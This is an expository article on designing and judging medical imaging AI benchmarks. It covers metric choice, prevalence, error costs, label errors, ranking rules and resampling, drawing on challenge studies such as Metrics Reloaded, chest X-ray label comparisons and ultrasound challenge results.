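Scores for outlines cover only the metastases that an algorithm found, so finding difficult ones can lower its score. Suppose a test set has 10 large metastases and 10 small ones. Algorithm A finds only the large ones, with a Dice of 0.90 each. Algorithm B finds all 20, with a Dice of 0.90 on each large one and 0.70 on each small one. B's average is 0.80 and A's is 0.90, so B looks worse at outlining, although its outlines are just as good on the large metastases, the only ones that both algorithms found.

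One remedy is panoptic quality, which multiplies F₁ by the average intersection over union (IoU) of the matched objects. If neither algorithm has false positives, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.68. But an algorithm with an F₁ of 0.9 and an average IoU of 0.6 gets the same panoptic quality as one with an F₁ of 0.6 and an average IoU of 0.9. The first finds most metastases but outlines them poorly, and a doctor can correct the outlines. The second outlines metastases well but misses many of them. For radiosurgery, reporting detection and outlining separately is better, with results by metastasis size.

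The organisers also have to choose between pooling all metastases and averaging over patients. If one patient has 20 metastases and three others have one each, an algorithm that finds 18 of the 20 and none of the others has a pooled sensitivity of 78% but an average sensitivity over patients of 22.5%. Maier-Hein and colleagues generally recommend averages that account for the grouping of lesions within patients.

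Averaging over patients means dividing by zero for some scans. The framework handles them as follows:

| Scan | Sensitivity | Precision (positive predictive value) |
|---|---|---|
| Has metastases, algorithm marks nothing | 0 | Leave out of the average |
| Has none, algorithm marks something | Leave out of the average | 0 |
| Has none, algorithm marks nothing | Leave out of the average | 1 |

These rules are sensible for sensitivity and precision. But the framework also leaves the first kind of scan out of the average F-score, which is a mistake if the F-score decides the ranking. If an algorithm has an F₁ of 0.8 on one scan and finds nothing on the next, its average would be 0.8 instead of 0.4. An algorithm could therefore raise its average by reporting nothing on hard scans. Organisers should score such scans as 0, which is the value the F-score formula gives without division by zero.

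For ordinary segmentation tasks, Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend giving a missing result the worst possible value. This value is 0 for Dice and could be the length of the image diagonal for the Hausdorff distance. They also provide reference code for every metric in their framework, which is safer than letting each team write its own.

### How prevalence changes the score

A hospital might also want software for the simpler task of detecting whether a scan shows any metastases. Organisers then have to consider how common metastases are in the test set and in the clinic. The table shows an algorithm with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Maier-Hein and colleagues use the first two groups in the table as an example, and the third is closer to a screening population. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)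 measures the correlation between the algorithm's labels and the reference.

| Share of patients with the disease | Precision | Accuracy | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.85 |

The algorithm is the same in all three rows. Moving from the 50% group to the 90% group raises its accuracy and lowers its MCC, so a paper could report either an improvement or a decline. Only balanced accuracy stays constant. Organisers who want to compare results across hospitals should use metrics that don't depend on prevalence, such as sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy.

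Those metrics can still make a poor screening test look good. In another of the framework's examples, 11 of 10,111 people have the disease. The algorithm finds 10 of them and raises 100 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95, but only 9% of its positive results are correct. AUROC has the same weakness. In a simulation with a rare disease, it was 0.95 while average precision was 0.32.

The benchmark should also report precision at the prevalence expected in the clinic. The organisers can calculate this from sensitivity, specificity and that prevalence, without a new test set. The result may still be wrong if the clinic's patients have milder or less typical disease than those in the test set, because sensitivity may then change.

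### Putting a price on errors

Whether the algorithm in the screening example is useful depends on how the harm of a missed cancer compares with the harm of a false alarm. If the two count equally, the algorithm is worse than a program that calls everyone healthy, because it makes 101 errors and the program makes 11. Most doctors would reject equal weighting, because all 11 of the program's errors are missed cancers.

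A simple way to include the difference is through the threshold. The organisers require a sensitivity of, say, 95%, set each algorithm's threshold on separate cases to reach it, and compare specificities on the test set. This is easy to explain, and clinicians often have a minimum sensitivity in mind, but an algorithm gets no credit for reaching 98%.

Another way is to calculate the expected cost:

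expected cost = (cost of a miss × FN + cost of a false alarm × FP) / number of cases

Let the harm of a false alarm be 1 and the harm of a missed cancer be w. The algorithm's total harm is w + 100, and the total harm of calling everyone healthy is 11w. These are equal when w is 10, so the algorithm is better than calling everyone healthy if and only if a missed cancer is more than ten times as harmful as a false alarm.

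Net benefit starts from the risk at which a doctor would act. If t is that risk,

net benefit = (TP − FP × t / (1 − t)) / number of cases

A doctor who would accept 10 unnecessary biopsies to find one more cancer has a t of 1/11, so each false positive cancels a tenth of a true positive. The algorithm's net benefit is then (10 − 100/10) / 10,111, which is zero, the same as for biopsying nobody. If the doctor would accept 20 unnecessary biopsies, the net benefit is 5 / 10,111, equivalent to finding five cancers in the group with no false alarms. The counts are the same in both cases because the algorithm outputs only yes or no. If it gave a risk score, the doctor would apply a different threshold in each case, and the counts would change.

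Expected cost and net benefit agree here, but they have different requirements. Expected cost requires the organiser to set an explicit cost for each error. It extends to more than two classes, for example when mistaking a benign lesion for an aggressive tumour is worse than mistaking it for a slow-growing one. Net benefit treats the algorithm's scores as risks, so the scores have to be well calibrated. If the disease is rarer in a new hospital, the scores have to be recalibrated with labelled cases from that hospital, whereas expected cost only requires knowing the new prevalence and adjusting the threshold.

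Few clinicians can give an exact ratio, and patients may disagree with them. Organisers can plot each algorithm's net benefit over a plausible range, such as 5 to 30 biopsies per cancer found. If one algorithm has the highest net benefit throughout the range, the exact ratio doesn't affect which ranks first. If the leader changes within the range, organisers can report which algorithm is best at which ratios.

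Some errors in a tumour outline also matter more than others. A voxel-wise F-score with β above 1 penalises missing tumour more than including healthy tissue. For metastases next to the brainstem, a doctor might want the opposite.

### Image-quality metrics and radiologists' ratings

The framework doesn't yet cover algorithms that produce a new image, such as software that removes noise from X-rays. Researchers usually score these with formulas that compare the result with an original image. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores match the judgments of the people who read the images.

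The researchers took 323 chest X-rays from hospitals in Cambridge and made 1,571 altered images by changing settings such as contrast and sharpness. Five radiologists and reporting radiographers rated how usable each altered image was for diagnosis on a four-point scale. The researchers adjusted for raters who were generally strict or lenient, averaged the ratings, and compared the resulting ranking with each metric's ranking. The table gives Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

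| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with the raters |
|---|---|---|
| HaarPSI | Similarity of edges and textures to the original | 0.87 |
| MS-SSIM | SSIM at several scales | 0.84 |
| SSIM | Similarity of local brightness, contrast and structure | 0.78 |
| RMSE | Average size of the pixel differences | 0.66 |
| PSNR | Pixel differences relative to the brightest possible value | 0.52 |
| NIQE | How natural the image looks, without an original | 0.41 |
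| SNR | Signal relative to noise, without an original | 0.21 |

Fytas and colleagues conclude that common metrics, including SSIM and PSNR, often fail to match expert judgement. Their results support this for PSNR and SNR, but SSIM's correlation of 0.78 is fairly strong. The individual raters' correlations with the average rating, which included their own scores, were between 0.83 and 0.88, except for one at 0.65. Pairs of raters agreed less, with correlations from 0.34 to 0.74.

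The result for PSNR may partly reflect how the researchers calculated it. PSNR is a function of RMSE and a peak brightness. If the peak were the same for every image, PSNR and RMSE would rank the images identically and have correlations of the same strength. Their correlations differ (0.66 and 0.52), so the peak or the scaling of the images must have varied. HaarPSI also scored 0.87 when implemented in one programming language and 0.84 in another. A benchmark should therefore specify a metric's code and settings as well as its name.

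The experiment favoured metrics that compare an image with its original, because the researchers had selected originals with the display settings that clinicians preferred, and changing them usually made them worse. Fytas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only artificial changes. A neural network might instead produce a clean, sharp X-ray but erase a faint pneumothorax, which would change so few pixels that even the HaarPSI score could remain high. Anyone evaluating image reconstruction software should also have radiologists check the reconstructed images for specific findings.

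### Segmentation metrics and correction time

In *Evaluation of measures for assessing time-saving of automatic organ-at-risk segmentation* (2020), Vaassen, Hazelaar and colleagues tested which metrics predict how long clinicians spend correcting outlines. They timed the corrections for 20 patients with lung cancer. Dice correlated only weakly with the time needed (0.32, ignoring the sign). The correlation was 0.64 for the Hausdorff distance, 0.69 for surface Dice and 0.87 for added path length, which is the length of outline that the clinician has to redraw.

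This supports the framework's advice to add a boundary metric when someone will edit the outlines. However, the study was small and covered healthy organs, and correction time depends partly on the editing software. Correction time is also a poor measure of danger to the patient, because a missed 3 mm metastasis takes seconds to draw, but only if the doctor notices it is missing. A benchmark for brain metastases could use added path length to score the outlines, but it would still need sensitivity to score detection.

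### Metrics for AI-written reports

AI systems also write radiology reports, and organisers have to compare these with radiologists' reports. The oldest metrics count matching words or phrases. Suppose the radiologist wrote "Small left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." The table compares two possible AI reports.

| AI report | Words that also appear in the reference | Clinically correct? |
|---|---|---|
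| "Small right pneumothorax. No pleural effusion." | 5 of 6 | No, wrong side |
| "A little air in the left pleural space, no fluid." | 3 of 10 | Yes |

Word matching ranks the first report above the second, even though the first makes the dangerous error of naming the wrong side. Some newer metrics extract a list of findings from the generated report and from the reference, then compare the lists. These metrics can score the second report as correct, but they also give the first a perfect score if the lists don't include the side. Others extract the relations between findings, locations and descriptions, so they can detect the wrong side.

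Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023) tested several of these approaches in *Evaluating progress in automatic chest X-ray radiology report generation*. Radiologists compared candidate reports with the original reports for 50 chest X-rays and counted six types of error, including invented findings, missed findings, and mistakes about location or severity. RadGraph F1, which compares extracted findings and their relations, tracked the error counts better than BLEU, which matches phrases. A combination of several metrics tracked them better still.

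The researchers had used the metrics to select the candidates from a large collection of existing reports. A language model may make different errors, such as calling a finding "unchanged" when it was given no earlier film. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024) went further in *GREEN* and trained a language model to find and count the errors. This gives developers an explanation along with a score, but the model may miss the same kinds of errors that the system being evaluated makes. Organisers should have radiologists count errors in a sample of reports from the systems in the benchmark, and check that the metric ranks those systems in the same order as the radiologists' counts do.

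An error count also needs weights, because omitting a pneumothorax, which is an emergency, is more serious than omitting an old rib fracture. The purpose statement should specify which errors count as serious.

### Too many metrics

A table with a dozen metrics may not help someone who only wants to know which algorithm is best. It is hard to interpret, and it lets researchers emphasise whichever number favours their method. Reinke and colleagues report that biomedical image analysis competitions used 97 different metrics over about 15 years.

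Selective reporting can make a new method look better than an equally good one. Suppose that each metric puts either method ahead at random. With 10 independent metrics, the chance that the new method leads on at least one is 99.9%. Real metrics overlap, which lowers the figure, but an author looking for a favorable metric will usually find one. With three independent metrics, the chance is still 87.5%, so using fewer metrics isn't enough to prevent selective reporting.

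A benchmark should use a few metrics that measure different things, and fix them before anyone sees results. Maier-Hein and colleagues separate primary metrics, which determine the ranking, from secondary ones, which help people understand it. They also advise against ranking on closely related metrics. For example, adding intersection over union to Dice gives the reader almost no new information. A study that examines one algorithm in depth has more reason to report many metrics, because nobody is using them to pick a winner.

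For brain metastases, the primary metrics could be F₂ for detection and NSD for the outlines of metastases at least 5 mm across. FROC, Dice and sensitivity by size could be secondary. The organisers would also have to fix β, the matching threshold and the surface tolerance, because three plausible values for each would give 27 versions of the same two metrics, and a researcher could try them all.

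A short list of metrics can still leave out something important, and the organisers may discover this only after the results arrive. They should report the extra metric, say that they added it later, and leave the ranking unchanged. The new metric can become a primary one in the next edition.

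## How truth, metric and ranking rule change which algorithm wins

Once organisers have chosen the reference standard, the metrics and the ranking rule, they can check whether another reasonable choice would have produced a different winner. Wrong labels are the easiest case to work through. They usually lower the scores of good algorithms, but their effect on the ranking depends on whether one algorithm's errors match those in the labels.

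### When wrong labels reverse a ranking

Suppose algorithm A classifies 90% of scans correctly and algorithm B 85%, and a data-entry fault flips 10% of the labels at random. Each algorithm now loses a tenth of its correct answers and gains a tenth of its wrong ones:

A: 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82

B: 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78

A's lead shrinks from 5 percentage points to 4, but A should still win. In general, randomly flipping a fraction f of the labels multiplies the lead by 1 − 2f. The flips don't change how often the two algorithms disagree, so the chance variation stays about the same. The organisers would therefore need about 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many scans to detect the smaller lead as reliably.

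Random label flips don't change the expected ranking of algorithms by accuracy or balanced accuracy, but they can change the ranking by sensitivity. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. After 10% of the labels flip, 45 of them and 95 healthy people are labeled positive. An algorithm can then raise its measured sensitivity by flagging more healthy people. An algorithm with a true sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% would have a measured sensitivity of 32%, while one with a true sensitivity of 85% and a false alarm rate of 20% would measure 41%.

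Errors that an algorithm shares with the readers are more dangerous. Suppose biopsies show that 20 of 100 patients have cancer, but readers identify only 15 of them from the scans. Algorithm A flags those 15 and two healthy patients. Algorithm B flags 14 of those 15, the five patients with cancer the readers missed, and the same two healthy patients.

| Reference | Algorithm | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct answers |
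|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | A | 100% | 98% | 98 |
| Readers | B | 93% | 92% | 92 |
| Biopsy | A | 75% | 98% | 93 |
| Biopsy | B | 95% | 98% | 97 |

A wins against the readers' labels, and B wins against the biopsies. Only 5% of the readers' labels are wrong, half as many as in the example with random flips. For yes-or-no labels, the effect on B's lead is

measured lead = true lead − 2 × (B's extra correct answers on the mislabelled cases)

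which here is 4 − 2 × 5 = −6. The order reverses whenever the better algorithm earns more than half of its lead on mislabelled cases. Collecting more scans of the same kind doesn't help, because A's false lead grows in proportion.

### The same X-rays with two sets of labels

Fytas and colleagues labelled 650 chest X-rays twice. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the written reports without seeing the images.

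The researchers then ranked 34 models by AUROC under each set of labels. Ten were vision-language models, which learn from X-rays paired with reports. The researchers had fine-tuned these ten on about 13,000 more X-rays from the same hospital. The table gives Spearman's correlation between the ranking from the image labels and the ranking from each consultant's report labels.

| Finding | All models | Fine-tuned vision-language models |
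|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.96, 0.96 | 0.83, 0.82 |
| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) | 0.88, 0.89 | 0.55, 0.63 |
| Lung opacity (any unusually dense area) | 0.80, 0.81 | 0.77, 0.78 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.80, 0.87 | 0.21, 0.20 |

For atelectasis, the model that came first under both sets of report labels was ninth under the image labels. For consolidation, the winner under the image labels was thirteenth under the report labels. But one model, MRM, came first for lung opacity under every set of labels, and also on AUROC averaged over all four findings.

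The image and report labels differed greatly. Of the 165 X-rays with atelectasis according to the image labels, 123 had no positive report label. The mismatch ran the other way for consolidation, where 93 of the 148 X-rays with a positive report label had no positive image label. The two consultants agreed almost perfectly on which reports mentioned consolidation (kappa 0.94), but agreement between report and image labels was low (about 0.22). Readers can therefore apply one truth criterion very consistently and still produce a different ranking from readers who apply another.

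The low correlation for atelectasis may partly reflect one reader's threshold for calling it, rather than a general difference between images and reports. One consultant saw atelectasis on 44 images and the other on 165. The final image labels have exactly the same counts as the second consultant's (165 positive, 37 uncertain and 448 negative), so the senior radiologist seems to have sided with that consultant every time.

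Many of the models also had almost equal scores. Fytas and colleagues repeated the experiment on 735 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection, and found correlations of 0.00 and −0.04 for consolidation among the fine-tuned models. By the image labels, all ten of those models had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.82, so small changes in score can reorder them. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of labels can decide which of several similar models ranks first, but weaker evidence that it can put a poor model ahead of a strong one.

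Fytas and colleagues suggest image labels for benchmarks of what software can detect on the film, and report labels for benchmarks of the conclusions doctors reach with the patient's history. They also ask researchers to state which part of the report their labels come from. On MIMIC-CXR, labels from the "findings" and "impression" sections of the same reports had an average kappa of only 0.31.

### Rescoring the 2015 segmentation contests

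In 2018, Maier-Hein and colleagues published the first broad study of how easily challenge rankings change. They requested each algorithm's score on each test case from the organisers of every 2015 segmentation challenge that they knew of. Thirteen of the 14 organisers supplied the data, and 56 tasks had enough algorithms and cases to analyse. The researchers then changed one decision at a time and recalculated the rankings.

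Only four tasks had separate outlines from several readers, which allowed 13 comparisons between pairs of readers.

| Metric | Comparisons in which the ranking changed | Range of Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Dice | 15% | 0.78 to 1 |
| Hausdorff distance | 46% | −0.02 to 1 |
| HD95 | 62% | 0.07 to 1 |

A tau of −0.02 means that one reader's ranking was useless for predicting the other's. But these percentages are a poor guide to challenges in general, because ten of the 13 comparisons came from a single task with five readers. They do suggest that boundary metrics are more sensitive than Dice to who drew the reference, which is plausible because a stray mark by one reader can determine the Hausdorff distance but hardly changes the overlap.

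Switching between two versions of the same metric could also change the winner. In one task, the algorithm ranked last of ten by the Hausdorff distance came first by HD95. A few wrongly labelled voxels far from the organ could cause this, because HD95 ignores the largest distances. Readers cannot reproduce a ranking if the paper reports "the Hausdorff distance" without saying which version it used.

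### Averaging scores or averaging ranks

The ranking rule can change the order even when everyone agrees on the labels and the metric. Suppose three algorithms outline the liver on five scans, with these Dice scores:

| Scan | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (each) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Mean Dice | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Median Dice | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Mean rank | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

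Organisers can average each algorithm's scores and then rank the averages (aggregate, then rank). With the mean, the order is B, C, A. They can instead rank the algorithms on each scan and then average the ranks (rank, then aggregate). The order is then A, B, C, because A's failure on the fifth scan lowers it by only two places on that scan. Ranking by median score also puts A first, since the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst scan was.

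The right ranking rule depends on how the hospital would use the outlines. If a clinician checks every outline and redraws the failures, A saves the most work. If the outlines go straight into a calculation that nobody checks, the failure on the fifth scan could harm a patient, and the mean score reflects that failure better than the mean rank does. If the purpose statement specifies who checks the output, the organizers can choose the rule before any team submits.

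Another weakness of averaging ranks is that a third algorithm can decide which of two others wins. Suppose X beats Y on three of five scans. If only these two compete, X wins with a mean rank of 1.4 to Y's 1.6. Then the team behind Y also enters Z, a slightly worse version of Y. Z comes last on the three scans that X wins, and between Y and X on the other two. X's mean rank worsens to 1.8 while Y's stays at 1.6, so Y wins although neither X nor Y has changed. Organisers who average ranks should therefore limit each team to one entry. Ranking by mean Dice avoids this problem because an algorithm's mean Dice doesn't depend on the other entries.

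In the 2015 data, Maier-Hein and colleagues found that some changes to the ranking rule changed almost every team's rank. Rankings were significantly more stable when the organisers averaged each team's scores before ranking, and when they used the mean instead of the median. They recommend both, but stability shouldn't be the only criterion. A median may be the better choice for software whose rare failures are obvious and harmless.

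Competitions that use several metrics also need a rule for combining them, and Maier-Hein and colleagues counted ten different rules in use. If two metrics measure the same property, any of these rules gives that property extra weight. Reinke and colleagues cite an analysis of 138 competitions, including three whose organizers had unknowingly used the same metric twice, under different names or in different versions.

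### Leaving out the difficult cases

If A's team had submitted nothing for the fifth scan and the scoring code had skipped it, A's mean Dice would have been 0.92, and A would have won under every rule in the table. Maier-Hein and colleagues tested how often real teams could have done this by deleting each algorithm's results with a Dice below 0.5. A team could probably find most of these failures by looking at its own outlines, without knowing the correct answers.

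Of the 419 algorithms that didn't win, 25% would each have come first if only their own failures had been withheld. In 9% of the tasks, every team could have won this way, though the study doesn't show that anyone cheated. In the wider survey of challenges, 82% of the tasks came with no information about how missing results were treated.

Organisers who rank algorithms on each scan can put a missing result last. Those who average scores can give it the worst possible value, as Metrics Reloaded recommends. They should announce this penalty in advance so that teams know they can't gain by leaving out a failure.

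### Resampling the test cases

A ranking can also depend on which patients are in the test set. Organisers usually check this with the bootstrap. A computer draws 100 cases at random from a test set of 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so some cases appear several times and about 37 don't appear at all. It ranks the algorithms on this new set and repeats the process, often 1,000 times. The organisers can then report how often each algorithm came first.

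When Maier-Hein and colleagues did this for the 2015 tasks, the winner stayed first in only 21% of them with Dice, 11% with the Hausdorff distance and 9% with HD95. Leaving out a single case was sometimes enough to change the winner. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could come first this way. Test sets have grown since then, which should make rankings more stable.

Recent challenges still have close finishes. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) reports on RARE25, a challenge to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus. The organisers ranked teams by precision at the threshold that finds 90% of the cases. The winner, ISMY, came first in 60.0% of the bootstrap samples, and UT in 30.0%. By the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds, UT came first in 58.0% of samples and MEDAI in 40.2%. A third team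 came first in another 1.4%, which leaves at most 0.4% for ISMY. The choice of metric therefore affected ISMY's chances far more than the choice of patients did.

Organisers sometimes also use the bootstrap to choose a metric. In a challenge on heart MRI, *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion* (2025) found that ranking by weighted kappa was more stable across bootstrap samples than ranking by accuracy, and took this as support for kappa. Kappa was a reasonable choice because the quality grades were unevenly distributed, but its stability adds little support, since a ranking unrelated to performance, such as alphabetical order, would also be stable.

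Many organisers report confidence intervals instead, which give a plausible range for each algorithm's score. In MARIO, a challenge on retinal scans, *Deep Learning for Retinal Degeneration Assessment* (2025) found that the 95% intervals of the top two teams in one task didn't overlap, while those of the teams from third to ninth place overlapped substantially. Naming a winner would have meant little in another task, predicting how the disease would develop, because no two teams differed significantly and the best team got its score almost entirely by predicting "stable", the most common outcome.

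Two algorithms tested on the same cases can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose A is right on 450 of 500 images and B on 435. Their intervals overlap, at roughly 87% to 93% and 84% to 90%. But if A is right wherever B is, then A is also right on all 15 images where they differ, and equally good algorithms would produce such a one-sided split less than once in 10,000 times. McNemar's test, which the MARIO organisers used, is based only on the images that exactly one algorithm gets right.

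The FOMO25 challenge for brain MRI compared each pair of teams with a permutation test. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) describes how the organisers randomly swapped the two teams' predictions for individual patients 100,000 times and checked how often chance alone produced a gap in rank as large as the real one. A team counted as better only if it beat the other on all the tasks. Most of the significant differences were between teams near opposite ends of the leaderboard, so the organisers advise reading it as a set of tiers. In one track, a different team came first on each of the three tasks.

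*Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) provides free code that organisers can use instead of writing their own. Organisers should still run more than one kind of test, because Maier-Hein and colleagues found tasks in which the winner was significantly better than the runner-up but the ranking varied a lot under the bootstrap, and others in which the winner was not significantly better but the ranking was stable.

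### Claims to beat the state of the art

The same uncertainty affects the benchmark comparisons that researchers usually make when they publish a new method. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers on classification and segmentation from the 2023 MICCAI conference. More than 80% claimed that the new method was better than existing ones, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported this with a significance test. The median lead over the next-best method was 0.01 in accuracy or Dice.

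Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the second-placed method was really at least as good as the first. For segmentation, with n test cases, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and a correlation r between the two methods' Dice scores,

probability = T( −√n × difference in mean Dice / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂) )

where T is the cumulative distribution of Student's t with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Few papers give r, so the researchers used 0.67, the median from an earlier challenge covering ten tasks. Take a lead of 0.01 on 62 cases, the median test set, and suppose both standard deviations are 0.15. The probability that the lead is illusory is then about 26%. With 620 cases it would be about 2%.

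| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with enough information | 43 | 131 |
| Probability above 5% | 86% | 53% |
| Probability above 30% | 58% | 25% |

For 86% of the classification papers, the researchers estimated at least a 1 in 20 chance that the new method wasn't better. That doesn't mean 86% of the papers' claims are false.

The classification figures also rest on a pessimistic assumption. For each paper, Christodoulou and colleagues had to guess how often both methods were right on the same image, and they started from 67%. But two methods with accuracies of 90% and 89% must both be right on at least 79% of images. Where 67% was impossibly low, they used the lowest possible value, which assumes that the two methods never fail on the same image. Real networks often fail on the same images, as all five designs tested by Cino and colleagues did on 190 skin images.

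Shared mistakes change the probabilities but probably not the conclusion. With 500 test images, the median for classification, and accuracies of 90% and 89%, the probability is 31% if the methods never fail on the same image. If they share 35 mistakes, which seems more realistic, it falls to 20%, still well above 5%. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the calculation with more overlap and reached the same conclusion. They estimate that a lead of 0.01 needs at least eight times the usual number of test images for classification, and ten times for segmentation.

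The calculation accounts only for chance differences between test cases. It doesn't account for researchers trying many versions of a method on the test set and reporting the best, and it assumes every label is correct, so the true risk could be higher in some papers.

### A ranking that held under resampling

Some leaderboards remain stable when tested. In a 2024 challenge, algorithms had to find the frames suitable for measurement in ultrasound videos of women in labour, outline the baby's head and the mother's pubic bone, and measure how far the head had descended. In *Beyond Benchmarks of IUGC*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared seven teams and the organisers' own baseline on 300 test videos from three hospitals. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and tried five ranking rules, including means, medians, average ranks and a count of significant wins.

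The team Ganjie kept first place overall and also came first on all four classification metrics under each of the five rules. Average ranks at different hospitals were strongly correlated (0.81 to 0.94), even though every algorithm did worse on videos from one hospital, which used a different ultrasound machine. Bai and colleagues conclude that the order of the leading teams is robust. Ganjie's results are real evidence, at least in its case, against the idea that challenge winners are mostly lucky.

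The rest of the order is less stable. Across the bootstrap samples, Ganjie's overall rank ranged from first to third, ViCBiC's from first to fifth, and BioMedIA's from first to sixth. On one of the two measurements, the distance between head and pubic bone, BioMedIA came first under most ranking rules but fourth when the organisers averaged the errors before ranking.

Ganjie's win also depends on how the organisers weighted the tasks. They weighted all nine metrics equally, and four of them measure classification, Ganjie's best task. Readers can use the published average scores to compare this rule with one that weights the three tasks equally.

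| | Ganjie | ViCBiC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank, classification (4 metrics) | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mean rank, segmentation (3 metrics) | 3.67 | 1.00 |
| Mean rank, measurement (2 metrics) | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| All nine metrics weighted equally | 2.33 | 2.89 |
| All three tasks weighted equally | 2.56 | 2.50 |

With equal weight for each task, ViCBiC wins narrowly. This didn't show up under the five ranking rules because the organisers varied how they combined the videos but didn't change how much each task counted. Doctors who mainly want an accurate measurement could reasonably prefer ViCBiC.

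### Why resampling misses a shared bias

The ultrasound labels came from one expert. Two others labelled 150 of the test videos for comparison, and agreement on the measurements was only moderate, with intraclass correlations of 0.53 for the angle of the head and 0.46 for the distance (1 is perfect agreement). Bai and colleagues argue that the ranking is still reliable because it held under resampling and every algorithm was evaluated against the same labels.

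That argument works only if the expert's errors are unrelated to the algorithms' errors. Suppose the expert always measures the angle 3 degrees too large. An algorithm that makes the same error gets a perfect score, while one that measures the true angle is scored as 3 degrees off on every video. The bootstrap draws different videos but always keeps the expert's labels, so the biased algorithm wins in all 1,000 samples.

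In the example with 100 cancer scans, bootstrapping would make the wrong ranking look almost certain. Against the readers' labels, A and B differ on six scans, and all six favour A. A therefore wins in every bootstrap sample that includes at least one of the six. The probability that a sample includes none of them is 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so A, the worse algorithm, would come first in about 99.8% of samples and tie in the rest.

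To detect this kind of bias, organisers have to score the algorithms on the same cases with different labels. The ultrasound organisers could already do this by ranking the algorithms against each of the three experts in turn on the 150 videos. If the same team wins each time, its victory doesn't depend on one expert's habits. Organisers with several readings per case can also resample the readers' votes, as Lionetti and colleagues did to compare the stability of soft and ordinary scoring.

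Organisers should also vary the rule for combining annotations. Lampert and colleagues built seven references from the same annotations, including one with every pixel that any annotator had marked, two based on different voting thresholds, and one from STAPLE. An algorithm's rank depended heavily on which reference they used, and for some image collections they concluded that algorithms can't be ranked confidently using a single reference. Most of the collections weren't medical, but the test takes little extra work for any organiser who has kept the individual annotations.

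If all three ultrasound experts overestimated the angle, though, the biased algorithm would win when scored against any of their measurements. Only an independent source, like the biopsies in the cancer example, could expose the error.

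## Checking a published benchmark

Usually only the organisers have the data needed to resample the test cases or rescore against other labels. Someone deciding whether to trust a leaderboard must rely on the paper, perhaps a website, and whatever the organisers wrote down about their decisions.

### Seven checks

These checks are best made in order, because good statistics can't fix a ranking based on the wrong question. The last column gives the share of tasks that left the information out, among the 549 tasks up to 2016 that Maier-Hein and colleagues surveyed.

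| Check | A good report contains | What a gap puts in doubt | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The patients, the decision, and what counts as a good algorithm | Whether the ranking applies to your problem | 62% (aim), 35% (target patients) |
| Truth criterion | A labelling rule that another team could apply, including to borderline cases | Whether the winner found disease or copied a convention | 66% |
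| Readers | How many, their training, and what they knew about the patient | Whether the labels could come from the image | 22% |
| Disagreement | How often readers differed, how the organisers combined readings, and how many cases they dropped | Whether the hard cases are still in the test set | 66% |
| Metrics | A clinical reason for each one | Whether another sensible metric would change the order | 77% |
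| Ranking rule | The formula and the penalty for missing results, both fixed in advance | Whether the organisers could have picked the winner | 64% (formula), 82% (missing results) |
| Uncertainty | Intervals, resampling or significance tests | Whether neighbouring places differ at all | 95% |

Some of these percentages overstate the problem. Only 38% of the tasks produced a final ranking, so most of those without a formula didn't need one. A task with one annotator has no readings to combine, but 45% of the tasks with several annotators had no explanation of how their readings were combined. The 66% for the truth criterion and the 77% for metrics are harder to excuse, because nearly every task had a reference that somebody made, and all of them needed a metric.

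Later surveys also found large gaps in labelling instructions and in the reasons given for choosing metrics, but they defined these items differently, so the figures can't be used to show a trend.

Readers can sometimes work out what a paper leaves out. If it lists each team's average score on every metric, they can try another ranking rule. But they can't tell from a results table how the annotators handled a borderline lesion, so a missing labelling rule should reduce trust in a benchmark more than a missing confidence interval.

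It also helps to know roughly how many labels are wrong. If a share f of yes-or-no labels is wrong, the errors can inflate one algorithm's lead in accuracy by at most 2f. With 3% wrong labels, a lead of more than 6 percentage points is real on those test cases, whichever labels are wrong, but a lead of 2 points might be due to the errors.

### Who labelled the images

The same gaps appear in the evidence for products on sale. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) covers 36 AI systems for analysing eye images, all approved by regulators in Europe, Australia or the United States. Researchers had tested the systems' diagnostic accuracy on 167 datasets. One grader labelled the images in 17% of these datasets, two in 26%, and three or more in 25%. The number of graders was not reported for the remaining 32%.

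Studies described the graders in some way for 84% of the datasets, but often only as "trained graders" or "experts". Some studies with a single grader asked for a second opinion only where the grader and the AI disagreed. With yes-or-no labels, this can raise the AI's score but not lower it, because the label changes only if the second reader agrees with the AI.

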